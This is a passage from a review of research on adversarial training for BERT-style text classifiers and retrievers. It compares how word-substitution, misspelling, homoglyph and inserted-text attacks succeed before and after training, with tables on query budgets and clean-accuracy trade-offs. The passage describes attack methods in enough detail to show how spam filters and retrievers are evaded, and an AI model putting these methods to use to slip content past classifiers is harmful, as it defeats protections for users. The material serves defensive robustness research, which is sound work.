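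Robustness against the other attacks improved much less evenly. On IMDB all the other attacks became noticeably less successful, while on MR and SNLI most of their success rates fell by only a few points. TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose by two points, although a difference that small on 1,000 texts may well be chance. For RoBERTa it fell from 74.5% to 68.7%. Training lowered the success rates of the four attacks from earlier papers in all but five of 64 cases (counting both models, both versions of A2T and all four datasets), as Yoo and Qi emphasise, but many of the reductions are too small to help a developer much.

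A2T's cap of 10% on changed words may explain part of this pattern, since TextFooler has no cap. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler changed an average of 6.1% of the words when it attacked BERT on IMDB, but 13.9% on Yelp, 16.7% on MR and 18.5% on SNLI. IMDB is the only one of the four datasets where TextFooler's average edit is within A2T's cap, and the only one where TextFooler's success rate fell by more than about five points. A2T can change at most two words in a 20-word sentence, so a model trained on its output is not trained on the heavier edits that TextFooler makes. A2T fooled the ordinary BERT on only 20.9% of the MR sentences, while TextFooler fooled it on 91.6%.

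The strong result against the particle swarm attack may overstate the gain in robustness. In the benchmark of search methods, particle swarm used more than 20,000 queries per success on Yelp reviews, but Yoo and Qi limited it to 5,000. Its low success rate on IMDB, even against the ordinary BERT, suggests that it often ran out of queries. If so, a model that is only slightly harder to fool would look much more robust.

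Training with the masked-model variant of A2T transferred worse to other attacks in some cases. On Yelp, it raised TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 55.9% to 67.7%. Yoo and Qi suspect that a masked language model often proposes words that fit the sentence but change its meaning, which would put wrong labels into the training data.

### A benchmark with common rules

Li and colleagues designed their benchmark because papers on defences had used attacks with such different settings that nobody could compare the results. They fixed four limits for every attack:

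- The edited text must score at least 0.84 on a sentence-similarity model.
- A word may have at most 50 candidate substitutes. The researchers chose this number because accuracy under attack barely fell any further beyond it.
- The attack may change at most 30% of the words in an AG News item and at most 10% in an IMDB review. With average lengths of 44 and 208 words, this comes to about 13 and 21 words.
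- The attack may make at most 50 queries for each word in the text.

Li and colleagues also barred defenders from using the attackers' list of synonyms, arguing that a real defender cannot know it. Defences that needed synonyms had to take them from ordinary embeddings, while the attacks used embeddings adjusted for synonyms. When they relaxed this rule for three other defences that rely on synonym lists, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose by 11 to 16 points.

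The benchmark compared a dozen defences for BERT against attacks by TextFooler, TextBugger (which also misspells words) and BERT-Attack (which takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions). With adversarial augmentation, accuracy under attack changed as follows.

| Attack | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 19.1% → 38.6% | 10.3% → 19.0% |
| TextBugger | 23.5% → 43.3% | 5.3% → 16.1% |
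| BERT-Attack | 27.2% → 42.9% | 5.8% → 7.4% |

On AG News, augmentation roughly doubled accuracy under TextFooler and was one of the better defences in the comparison. On IMDB the gains were about half as large, and against BERT-Attack there was hardly any gain. Li and colleagues note that augmentation, unlike most of the other defences, has to know the attack beforehand to generate its training texts. Its results are therefore best read as robustness to an attack that the defender expected.

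### Repeated retraining on four datasets

Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, compared their own method with a baseline of conventional adversarial augmentation. For the baseline, they trained a model, attacked its training texts, trained on the original and edited texts together, and then attacked the updated model, continuing for three to five rounds. In each round they attacked all the training texts of the two small datasets, SST-2 (6,920 single sentences from movie reviews) and TREC (5,000 short questions), and 10,000 randomly chosen texts from each of the two large ones, IMDB and AG News.

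With TextFooler as both the training and the test attack, BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 3.8% to 23.3% on IMDB and from 11.8% to 30.7% on AG News. It rose less on TREC, from 37.6% to 40.0%, and on SST-2, from 4.7% to 5.6%. The SST-2 gain amounts to about 16 of the 1,821 test sentences.

Chen and Ji also tested the SST-2 models against six attacks not used in training. BERT gained 2.3 points against the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, 1 to 1.5 points against PWWS, BAE and an improved genetic attack, and less than half a point against the other two. Training helped no less against these attacks than against the one used in training, but it helped very little in both cases. A convolutional network did even worse, and its accuracy under the original genetic attack fell from 20.3% to 16.4%.

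### Why the results disagree

At first sight, the gain of 19.5 points that Li and colleagues found under TextFooler is hard to reconcile with the gain of 0.9 points that Chen and Ji found on SST-2. But the two results come from different datasets, and most of the disagreement disappears when the comparison is between results on the same one. The table collects the accuracy of BERT under fresh TextFooler attacks, before and after training on adversarial examples. Yoo and Qi reported success rates, which convert to accuracy under attack through

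accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

so their figures are approximate. They trained with A2T, not TextFooler.

| Dataset | Study | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Yoo and Qi | 14% | 32% | +18 |
| IMDB | Li and colleagues | 10.3% | 19.0% | +8.7 |
| IMDB | Chen and Ji | 3.8% | 23.3% | +19.4 |
| Yelp | Yoo and Qi | 42% | 41% | −2 |
| AG News | Li and colleagues | 19.1% | 38.6% | +19.5 |
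| AG News | Chen and Ji | 11.8% | 30.7% | +18.8 |
| MR | Jin and colleagues | 11.5% | 18.7% | +7.2 |
| MR | Yoo and Qi | 7% | 8% | +1 |
| SST-2 | Chen and Ji | 4.7% | 5.6% | +0.9 |
| SNLI | Jin and colleagues | 4.0% | 8.3% | +4.3 |
| SNLI | Yoo and Qi | 2% | 7% | +5 |

The two results on AG News are nearly the same, as are the two on SNLI. Gains are 9 to about 20 points on IMDB and AG News, but mostly one to five points on single sentences. The exception is the seven-point gain on MR, which was not reproduced with five seeds.

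Text length does not explain this in a simple way. Li and colleagues suggest that long texts are harder to defend because they give the attack more possible edits. This fits their own results on IMDB and AG News but not the table as a whole, where the shortest texts gained the least and the long Yelp reviews gained nothing.

On single sentences, it may matter more that few words carry the sentiment. If a sentence depends on one adjective, an attack with loose limits can often replace it with a word that means something else, and training should not teach the model to ignore such a change. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* offers some support for this. When the researchers tightened the limits until people agreed that the edits preserved the meaning, TextFooler's success rate on MR fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. A stricter test might therefore reject most of the attacks that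 still succeed after adversarial training.

Limits on edits probably also explain why the studies start from different accuracies under attack. Chen and Ji used TextFooler's default settings, which don't cap the share of changed words, and the attack reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 3.8%. With Li and colleagues' cap of 10%, it reduced accuracy to 10.3%. Query budgets seem less important. Li and colleagues allowed 50 queries per word, which hardly restricts TextFooler because it needs at most about 51 per word. Yoo and Qi's cap of 5,000 queries could stop the attack early on a long review, which might take more than 10,000 in the worst case. This would happen more often with a model that is harder to fool.

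The number of attacked texts helps to explain the null result of Alzantot and colleagues. Chen and Ji also trained an LSTM on IMDB, but they attacked 10,000 reviews per round for several rounds instead of collecting 1,000 adversarial examples once. The LSTM's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 0.2% to 29.2%. The two studies used different attacks, so their results are not directly comparable, but this improvement makes it unlikely that LSTMs cannot benefit from adversarial training. On single sentences, however, more examples don't seem to be enough. Training on the 7,382 examples that TextFooler produced on MR made no reliable difference, and neither did three to five rounds of attacks on all of SST-2.

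These explanations don't account for some results. When Chen and Ji trained and tested with PWWS instead of TextFooler, BERT's accuracy under attack rose by only about one point on AG News, from 32.3% to 33.4%, but by almost 14 points on TREC. With TextFooler, AG News had gained more than TREC, even though both attacks replace words with synonyms.

### What a larger budget does to the results

The clearest evidence that a small attack budget can make a model look more robust than it is comes from outside text classification. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that give a text a score instead of a class, including retrievers, which find passages relevant to a search query. An attack on a retriever edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, so no one has to judge whether a label has changed to determine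 whether the attack succeeded.

One of their attacks makes crude edits, such as inserting, deleting and swapping characters or words, and chooses among them by beam search. They trained a BERT-based retriever to resist edits of this kind and then attacked it with two search budgets. With the smaller budget, the attack keeps 8 versions of the passage and tries 8 edits of each at every step, for up to 128 steps, or about 8,200 candidate texts in all. With the larger one, it keeps 16 versions and tries 16 edits of each, for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 candidates.

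| Retriever | Success rate, smaller budget | Success rate, larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial training | 9.3% | 78.0% |

After adversarial training, most attacks fail with the smaller budget, but with 16 times as many candidates the attack succeeds on more than three quarters of the passages. Tamber and colleagues warn that low budgets give "a false sense of robustness".

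Even with the larger budget, the attack needed 263 steps on average against the trained retriever, compared with 63 against the ordinary one (counting failures as 512). Having to take about four times as many steps may be enough to deter a spammer who pays for each query. A larger budget also doesn't always undo the gain in robustness. For one reranker, a model that sorts the passages a retriever has found, the strongest version of the same training cut the success rate of crude edits from 94.2% to 30.2% with the larger budget.

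These attacks do not have to preserve the passage's meaning or readability, and in one of the paper's examples the edited passage ends in long runs of gibberish. An attack on a classifier that may use only close synonyms has fewer edits available, so additional queries should help it less. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* tests this on an undefended BERT. Replacing TextFooler's greedy search with a genetic one raised the number of queries per text from 77 to 3,226 and the success rate on MR from 91.1% to 95.0%. Under the strict limits on meaning, the same replacement raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 12.0%. The benefit of a larger query budget thus depends partly on how many edits the rules allow. On a retrained model, a better search has more room to improve on a greedy one, because greedy search fails more often.

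### Attacks of a different kind

Most of the tests so far use only attacks that replace words, and this remains common. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) compares a new defence for BERT with eleven others against TextFooler alone, on samples of up to 1,000 test texts because attacks are slow to run. Such tests leave out other changes a spammer can make, such as misspelling words, reordering them, or adding text.

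In an early comparison across kinds of attack, Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM on 3,000 SST-2 sentences and attacked it with five methods. Training against TextFooler raised accuracy from 2.2% to 29.6% under TextFooler and from 23.5% to 40.1% under DeepWordBug, which misspells words. Accuracy fell under two other attacks, for example from 59.0% to 52.6% under one that imitates typing errors.

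Accuracy under the typing-error attack fell because the retrained model's clean accuracy had dropped from 77.3% to 61.9%, not because the attack had become more effective. The ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy shows that the attack succeeded on about 15% of the sentences that the retrained model got right, compared with 24% for the original model. Training therefore lowered the attack's success rate but also made the model less accurate under attack. A user of the classifier would care about accuracy under attack, because it counts all wrong answers, whether or not an attack caused them.

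*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tests how well robustness transfers to new attacks when BERT is used to filter spam text messages. The researchers trained one model on a limited class of adversarial examples and another on the full range, then compared them on attacks the first had not trained on. On five held-out attacks of the same class as its training examples, the first model was at most 2.3 points behind, and on two of them it was slightly ahead. The gap was 4.0 points when the attack reordered the message and 19.8 points when it used homoglyphs, characters that look like ordinary letters but have different computer codes. The researchers call this robustness "class-bounded". The evaluation set has only 300 messages, so noise could explain the small gaps, but not the homoglyph gap.

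The homoglyph result arises because BERT receives a word containing a foreign character as an unfamiliar string of fragments, and training on other edits teaches the model little about such fragments. A developer could address this more directly by converting look-alike characters back to normal letters before classification.

Tamber and colleagues found a similar difference between attacks that edit a text and attacks that add to it. The table shows the attacks' success rates against a reranker after medium-strength training. The attacks make crude edits, use the model's gradients to swap word fragments, replace words with suggestions from a masked language model, or insert an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage.

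| Training | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| Crude edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% |

Training on either kind of edit gave some protection against the other kind and none against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text stopped that attack almost completely but made the reranker slightly more vulnerable to edits. For inserted sentences, success means only that the relevant passage scores higher than before, so the last column can't be compared with the others.

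Training against one attack can also give some protection against another. For reward models, which score the answers of a language model, training on inserted text reduced the success rate of crude edits from 93.3% to 85.0%. The combined training, which also perturbs the model's embeddings, gave the broadest protection across the three types of model, although training aimed at a single attack sometimes did slightly better against that attack.

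## Accuracy on ordinary text

A spam filter also has to classify messages that nobody has edited to fool it, so a developer needs to know how adversarial augmentation affects accuracy on them. Researchers measure this in two ways. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unedited test texts from the same dataset as the training texts. Cross-domain accuracy is accuracy on unedited texts from a different dataset with the same classes, such as Yelp's business reviews for a model trained on IMDB's movie reviews. A model that relies less on the peculiarities of its training dataset may lose clean accuracy but gain cross-domain accuracy.

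### Synonyms and masked-language-model replacements

Yoo and Qi measured both for their models trained with A2T's synonym replacements and with its masked-language-model variant. For comparison, they trained other models on about as many new texts made without an attack. Some of these texts were the paraphrases made by translating through German (back-translation). Others came from SSMBA, which corrupts a text and then has a model such as BERT reconstruct it. The table shows clean accuracy in percent.

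| Model, dataset | Ordinary training | A2T | Masked-model variant | Back-translation | SSMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 93.97 | 94.49 | 93.05 | 93.97 | 93.94 |
| BERT, MR | 85.40 | 85.61 | 83.80 | 85.65 | 85.33 |
| BERT, Yelp | 96.34 | 96.68 | 95.85 | 96.46 | 96.28 |
| BERT, SNLI | 90.29 | 90.16 | 87.87 | 90.57 | 90.23 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 95.26 | 95.57 | 94.71 | 95.31 | 95.25 |
| RoBERTa, MR | 87.52 | 88.03 | 86.49 | 87.78 | 86.46 |
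| RoBERTa, Yelp | 97.26 | 97.45 | 96.84 | 97.25 | 97.16 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 91.56 | 91.16 | 88.56 | 90.79 | 91.38 |
| Average change | | +0.19 | −1.30 | +0.02 | −0.20 |

A2T raised clean accuracy in six of eight cases, by at most about half a percentage point. For BERT on IMDB, the gain of 0.52 points is 130 of 25,000 test reviews. On MR, the gain of 0.21 points is about two of 1,000 sentences. Yoo and Qi trained each model with three random seeds but do not report the variation between seeds, so there is no direct way to tell whether gains this small are real. If A2T had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, at least six of the eight would be gains about 14% of the time.

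The harm done by the masked-model variant is better established. Accuracy fell in all eight cases, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times, and the losses reached 3.0 points. (The odds are only a rough guide, since BERT and RoBERTa share the same datasets.)

Cross-domain accuracy gives a similar picture, with larger swings. MNLI poses the same task as SNLI but draws on more kinds of text.

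| Model, training → test | Ordinary training | A2T | Masked-model variant | Back-translation | SSMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB → Yelp | 92.13 | 92.50 | 90.67 | 91.73 | 91.59 |
| BERT, MR → Yelp | 90.60 | 88.45 | 85.32 | 89.46 | 89.49 |
| BERT, Yelp → IMDB | 88.31 | 89.24 | 85.01 | 88.77 | 88.54 |
| BERT, SNLI → MNLI | 73.34 | 73.79 | 70.93 | 72.82 | 73.27 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB → Yelp | 94.09 | 94.41 | 94.48 | 93.84 | 94.11 |
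| RoBERTa, MR → Yelp | 93.42 | 93.45 | 92.93 | 93.77 | 93.03 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp → IMDB | 91.94 | 91.86 | 90.44 | 91.76 | 91.90 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI → MNLI | 77.66 | 77.88 | 74.82 | 76.70 | 77.02 |
| Average change | | +0.01 | −2.11 | −0.33 | −0.32 |

A2T again improved cross-domain accuracy in six of eight cases, but the average change was almost zero because BERT trained on MR lost 2.15 points on Yelp. Back-translation and SSMBA each lowered it in six cases, although *SALAD* (2025), a paper on a newer augmentation method, describes SSMBA as particularly helpful on out-of-domain data. Yoo and Qi conclude that A2T can improve both kinds of accuracy. Their results are good evidence that it does little harm on average, but only weak evidence that it helps.

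### Losses in other experiments

Chen and Ji measured clean accuracy after their three to five rounds of retraining. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, first for training against TextFooler and then for training against PWWS. DeBERTa is a later model related to BERT.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +0.06, −0.44 | +0.79, +1.43 | −3.29, −0.21 | −1.40, −2.20 |
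| DeBERTa | +0.22, +0.60 | −0.94, +0.37 | −0.78, −0.66 | −0.80, 0.00 |
| LSTM | −2.08, −1.81 | +0.76, +0.34 | −0.79, +0.08 | −3.20, −1.20 |
| Convolutional network | −2.03, −0.76 | +0.18, +0.26 | −0.33, −0.02 | −2.00, −1.20 |

Accuracy rose in seven of eight cases on IMDB and fell in seven of eight on both AG News and TREC. The TREC test set has only 500 questions, so a 1.4-point loss amounts to seven questions. The losses there are consistent, however.

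The largest single loss is BERT's drop on AG News, from 93.59% to 90.30%, after training against TextFooler. With 7,600 test items, the drop is far too large to be explained by the choice of test texts. It could still be due to random variation between training runs, since Chen and Ji give one figure per model and no spread, and nobody else found a comparable loss on this dataset. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, adversarial augmentation changed BERT's clean accuracy from 94.5% to 94.4% on AG News and from 92.1% to 91.9% on IMDB. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020) introduced CLARE, an attack that uses a masked language model to replace, insert and merge words. Training BERT on CLARE's adversarial examples for AG News lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

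Whether a loss is worth accepting depends on how many texts an attacker will edit. If augmentation lowers clean accuracy by a points and raises accuracy under attack by b points, overall accuracy improves once the share of attacked texts exceeds

a / (a + b)

On AG News, augmentation lowers the accuracy of Chen and Ji's BERT by 3.29 points on ordinary text and raises it by 18.83 points under attack, so it improves overall accuracy only if attackers edit more than about 15% of all texts. Li and colleagues report a loss of 0.1 points and a gain of 19.5 for the same dataset and attack, which puts the threshold at about 0.5%. Augmentation can therefore make a classifier that faces few attacks less accurate overall, even when the gain under attack is much larger than the loss on ordinary text.

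Meng and Wattenhofer took convolutional and recurrent networks already trained on clean text and trained them further, adding new adversarial examples in every epoch. Clean accuracy gradually declined on IMDB but not on AG News, the reverse of Chen and Ji's results. Part of the decline may be ordinary overfitting, because they compared each model with its state before the extra epochs, not with a model trained on clean text for the same number of epochs.

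### Why accuracy rises or falls

Yoo and Qi attribute A2T's gains to regularisation, which means anything in training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Regularisation should help most when data are scarce, and one experiment with CLARE fits that expectation. With a tenth of the AG News training data, adding adversarial examples raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 83.6% to 85.6% and left BERT's unchanged at 92.5%. With all the data, adding them lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.5 points. But almost any additional text might help a small network with so little training data, and in Chen and Ji's experiments average accuracy fell most on the two smallest datasets, SST-2 and TREC.

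The most natural explanation for the masked-model variant's losses is label noise, since Yoo and Qi suspected that it produced examples with wrong labels. The two versions of A2T share their search and training schedule and differ mainly in where the replacement words come from. The largest losses in clean accuracy were on SNLI, where a single word often decides whether one sentence follows from another. The retraining experiment on MR in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* is also consistent with this explanation. BERT's clean accuracy fell after training on TextFooler's adversarial examples and rose slightly after training on those from a stricter version of that attack, though the researchers describe both effects as small.

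Other results are harder to reconcile with label noise. Meng and Wattenhofer asked people to classify 100 adversarial examples from each dataset. Human accuracy fell from 92% on the original IMDB reviews to 90% on the edited ones, and from 90% to 81% on AG News. If wrong labels had caused the loss of clean accuracy, the loss should have appeared on AG News, but it appeared on IMDB.

A third possibility is that adversarial examples make the model fit natural text less well, even when their labels are correct. Word replacement leaves errors that people rarely make. In 3,115 texts edited by TextFooler or the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, a grammar checker found "a" or "an" before a plural word 294 times, compared with 20 times in the originals. The MR experiment cannot separate this effect from label noise, because TextFooler's examples made up 43% of the augmented training set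 and the stricter examples 8%.

The share of edited text in the training data probably affects clean accuracy. When Morris and colleagues replaced the original sentences with adversarial examples instead of adding to them, their LSTM lost more than 15 points of clean accuracy. But the share does not explain BERT's loss on AG News well, because adversarial examples made up at most about 8% of Chen and Ji's training data there. Chen and Ji's own method also trains on TextFooler's examples, but it teaches the model to give a word and its replacement similar importance. BERT reached 94.07% with this method, slightly more than with ordinary training, so edited texts from the same attack need not lower accuracy on this dataset.

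### Is there a real conflict between robustness and accuracy?

The explanations so far concern flaws in the training data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that in a simple setting a trade-off exists whatever the training method. The same could happen with synonyms. Suppose some reviews give no clue to their label except the choice between "film" and "flick". Half are positive, and "film" appears in 60% of the positive ones and 40% of the negative ones. A classifier that treats "film" as positive and "flick" as negative is right on 60% of the reviews, but an attack that can swap the two words can fool it every time. A classifier that ignores the choice is right on 50%, with or without an attack. No classifier can match both the first one's accuracy on unaltered reviews and the second one's accuracy under attack.

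Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that such overlap does not occur in real image datasets. They found that images of different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and they attributed the loss of accuracy to current training methods. This result may not hold for text, because the distance between classes of text depends on which edits the rules allow. Under strict rules, a few synonym swaps will rarely turn one review into another with the opposite label, but the classes can overlap if an attack may replace "hardly memorable" with "just memorable", as TextFooler once did.

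Accuracy can also fall without any such conflict. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, proved that training on correctly labelled edits can increase the error on ordinary inputs even when the training method could represent a perfect model. In a version of their simplest example that uses words, a model scores how negative a text is, and the correct weights are 1 for "dull" and 0 for "film". Neither word occurs in the original training data, so a model that chooses the smallest weights (by sum of squares) consistent with its data gives both a weight of 0. The developer then adds a text that contains both words, with the correct score of 1, and the smallest weights that fit become 0.5 for each word. This halves the error on "dull" but introduces an error on "film". If ordinary texts contain at most one of the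 two words, the average squared error increases when "film" is more than three times as common as "dull".

The same thing happened in the linear model of the first section, where one training step on an edited review spread its correction over every word. More data should solve the problem, because the model would learn from other texts that "film" is neutral. In experiments on images, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the training set grew. The evidence from text is mixed. The large losses that Chen and Ji found on small datasets fit this pattern, but the CLARE experiment does not, because accuracy fell only with the full training set. Raghunathan and colleagues propose training the robust model to match an ordinary model's predictions on additional unlabelled data, which improved both robustness and clean accuracy on images.

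Making BERT robust to synonym attacks probably does not require losing accuracy on ordinary text, at least at the levels of robustness reached so far. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, four methods that perturb BERT's embeddings instead of its words raised clean accuracy on AG News from 94.5% to between 94.7% and 95.1%, and all four also raised accuracy under attack. A method that trains on the whole region between a word and its synonyms lowered clean accuracy from 94.5% to 92.3% on AG News and from 92.1% to 87.8% on IMDB, but this may be because the benchmark's rules restricted defenders to poorer synonyms.

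### Recent results and texts written by language models

Work from 2026 has not settled whether adversarial training helps or harms accuracy on ordinary text. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) found that adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of five models by roughly 1–2%. Tamber and colleagues, who studied search and reward models, call their training methods "frequently win-win" for robustness and ordinary effectiveness. Training on paraphrases was less useful in their experiments, improving robustness only weakly and inconsistently.

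A developer who mainly wants higher accuracy on ordinary text can also have a large language model write more training texts, without any attack. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, compared this with older methods on six datasets, in 267,300 training runs of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Accuracy usually did not differ significantly between paraphrases by GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 and a cheaper method in which BERT inserts words at random places. The paraphrases had a clear advantage only when the developer started with about 5 to 20 labelled texts per class. Making 15 new texts from each of 100 originals per class cost about $5 with a large language model and $0.30 with BERT.

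The paraphrases kept their labels. In a manual check of a tenth of the new texts, Cegin and colleagues found that all the language-model paraphrases were valid, compared with 95–97% of the texts with inserted or swapped words. Back-translations were 98–99% valid, but around 80% were duplicates, which may partly explain why back-translation had so little effect in Yoo and Qi's experiments. However, the survey *Multimodal Large Language Models for Image, Text, and Speech Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that generated texts can miss the context of domain-specific data, and that GPT-4 often put out-of-place words into Tamil texts. Cegin and colleagues' comparison did not include adversarial examples, so it does not show whether these would have raised clean accuracy more than paraphrases did.

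## Cheaper ways to make training perturbations

The attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial augmentation, so several methods drop the word-by-word search. The simplest picks synonyms at random. Others perturb the embeddings instead of the words, or calculate how much damage any permitted edit could do.

### Random synonyms without a check

An attack keeps only edits that fool the model. Ivgi and Berant skipped this check and added random edits from the same attack space to the training data. The edits could change at most 10% of the words, and the synonym filters were stricter than TextFooler's. They then attacked every trained model with both TextFooler and their own best-first search, which can return to an earlier version of the text when later edits don't help. The table shows the share of texts on which both attacks failed. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about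 Wikipedia paragraphs.

| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Training time on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% | ×1 |
| 1 random edit per text | 83.5% | 50.3% | 52.2% | ×1.5 |
| 12 random edits per text | 84.2% | 60.1% | 63.0% | ×11.5 |
| TextFooler, once | 83.5% | 49.0% | 61.5% | ×56 |
| Best-first search, once | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% | ×60 |
| Worst of 1,000 random edits, in every batch | 84.9% | 68.5% | 66.0% | ×249 |
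| TextFooler, in every batch | 84.0% | 67.4% | 65.3% | ×58 |
| Best-first search, in every batch | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% | ×271 |

On IMDB, one random edit per review gave about as much robustness as one TextFooler edit and took a small fraction of the training time. Ivgi and Berant conclude that attacking the training set once "seems misguided". Their BoolQ results support this less well, because one TextFooler edit per text gave about as much robustness as eight random ones (61.5% against 61.3%) and training took slightly less time (8.6 times the usual instead of 9.3).

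Searching in every batch helped much more, raising accuracy under attack on IMDB to 78.9%, far above the result from any number of random edits tested. However, this method differs from random augmentation both in picking harmful edits and in producing new ones throughout training. No run used new random edits in every batch without checking whether they fooled the model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the search.

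### Random replacement of important words

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, tested a procedure close to that missing version. For every batch, it does the following:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each word and marks up to 40% of the words, those with the largest gradients. It skips very common words.
2. For each marked word w, it collects all words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity to w above 0.5. The embeddings are the synonym-adjusted ones that TextFooler also uses.
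3. It draws a replacement v from these candidates with probability p(v) = (1 − cos(w, v)) / Σ (1 − cos(w, u)), where the sum runs over all candidates u.
4. It appends the edited texts to the batch under their original labels.

If "boring" had three candidates with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the procedure would choose them with probabilities of 11%, 33% and 56%. Hauser and colleagues favour dissimilar words because attacks also tend to end up with them. The procedure uses the gradient to choose where to edit, but it never tests whether an edit changes the prediction.

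They compared it with two kinds of adversarial training. One added TextFooler's adversarial examples for the whole training set, and the other ran a faster, gradient-guided attack on every batch. The Yelp data contained only reviews of fewer than 80 words.

| Training | AG News, hours | AG News, TextFooler success | Yelp, hours | Yelp, TextFooler success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 84.99% | 0.5 | 90.47% |
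| Random replacement | 5.6 | 52.37% | 9.1 | 29.79% |
| TextFooler, once | 45.2 | 56.20% | 56.9 | 95.12% |
| Gradient-guided attack, in every batch | 160.3 | 34.54% | 107.9 | 59.52% |

Training with random replacement lowered TextFooler's success rate from 84.99% to 52.37% on AG News and from 90.47% to 29.79% on Yelp, with almost no change in clean accuracy. It did better than training on TextFooler's own adversarial examples and took about an eighth of the time on AG News and a sixth on Yelp.

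The comparison favours random replacement in some respects. The model trained with random replacement had 12 epochs with new edits in each, while the model trained with TextFooler's examples had two epochs on a fixed set. On Yelp, Hauser and colleagues stopped training with the gradient-guided attack after five epochs, before the model had converged, because it took too long. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), who designed that attack, report better results in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*. Training with it cut TextFooler's success rate from 87.6% to 25.1% on AG News and from 94.3% to 52.4% on Yelp, though under different limits on edits. The attack picks the word with the largest gradient, then the substitute that moves the model's vector for the text furthest in the harmful direction, and repeats. It can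 process a batch of texts in parallel, but in Hauser and colleagues' runs an epoch still took more than 80 times as long as one of ordinary training.

One possible reason that edits nobody tested against the model help so much is that TextFooler succeeds by inserting words the model has hardly seen. On AG News, the words it removed occurred a median of 736 times in the training set, and the words it inserted occurred a median of 18 times. On Yelp the medians were 4,240 and 19. Random replacement puts many rare words into the training data under the right labels, and a model that has learned something about them is less likely to misclassify text that contains them. The amount of editing may matter too. TextFooler stops as soon as the prediction changes, and 26% of its adversarial examples on Yelp differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News. Hauser and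 colleagues suggest that this made the Yelp examples weak training data.

So a search doesn't seem necessary to make a classifier much more robust to an expected attack, and a single search before training is often a poor use of computation. But searching against the current model during training gave the most robust classifier on AG News and on all three of Ivgi and Berant's datasets.

Random replacement loses some generality because it needs a good guess at the attacker's synonyms. Hauser and colleagues sampled from the same embeddings as TextFooler, with the same similarity threshold. When they restricted other attacks to words above this threshold, the success rate of BERT-Attack on AG News fell only from 20.7% to 18.6%. They concede that editing 40% of a text's words may also change its meaning, but argue that the attacks do the same, since most of the attacks' swaps did not preserve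 meaning in their human evaluation.

At test time, they also averaged the classifier's outputs over eight randomly edited copies of the input, which brought TextFooler's success rate down to about 4% on both datasets. But the attack had targeted the model without averaging, so the result covers only adversarial examples made before averaging was added. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, attacks could query the whole system, and TextFooler succeeded on 66% of AG News texts against SAFER, a defence that averages outputs over copies of the input with random synonym substitutions.

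### Perturbing embeddings by gradient

A word cannot change by a small amount, but its embedding can. If E is the matrix that holds the embeddings of all the words in a text, a method can add a matrix δ of small numbers to it and look for the δ that does the most damage. Training then seeks the parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of

max L(θ, E + δ, y), taken over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

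The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so ε limits how far the embeddings may move in total. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the maximum in several steps:

δ_new = Π(δ + s · g/‖g‖)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, s is the length of the step, and Π shrinks the result to length ε if it is longer. Suppose an embedding has two dimensions and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. A step of length 0.1 from zero gives δ = (0.06, 0.08). If ε is 0.05, Π halves this to (0.03, 0.04).

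The resulting vector almost never matches the embedding of a word, because the gradient can point in any direction in embedding space. The method therefore needs no synonym list or grammar filter, but it trains the model on inputs that no text can produce.

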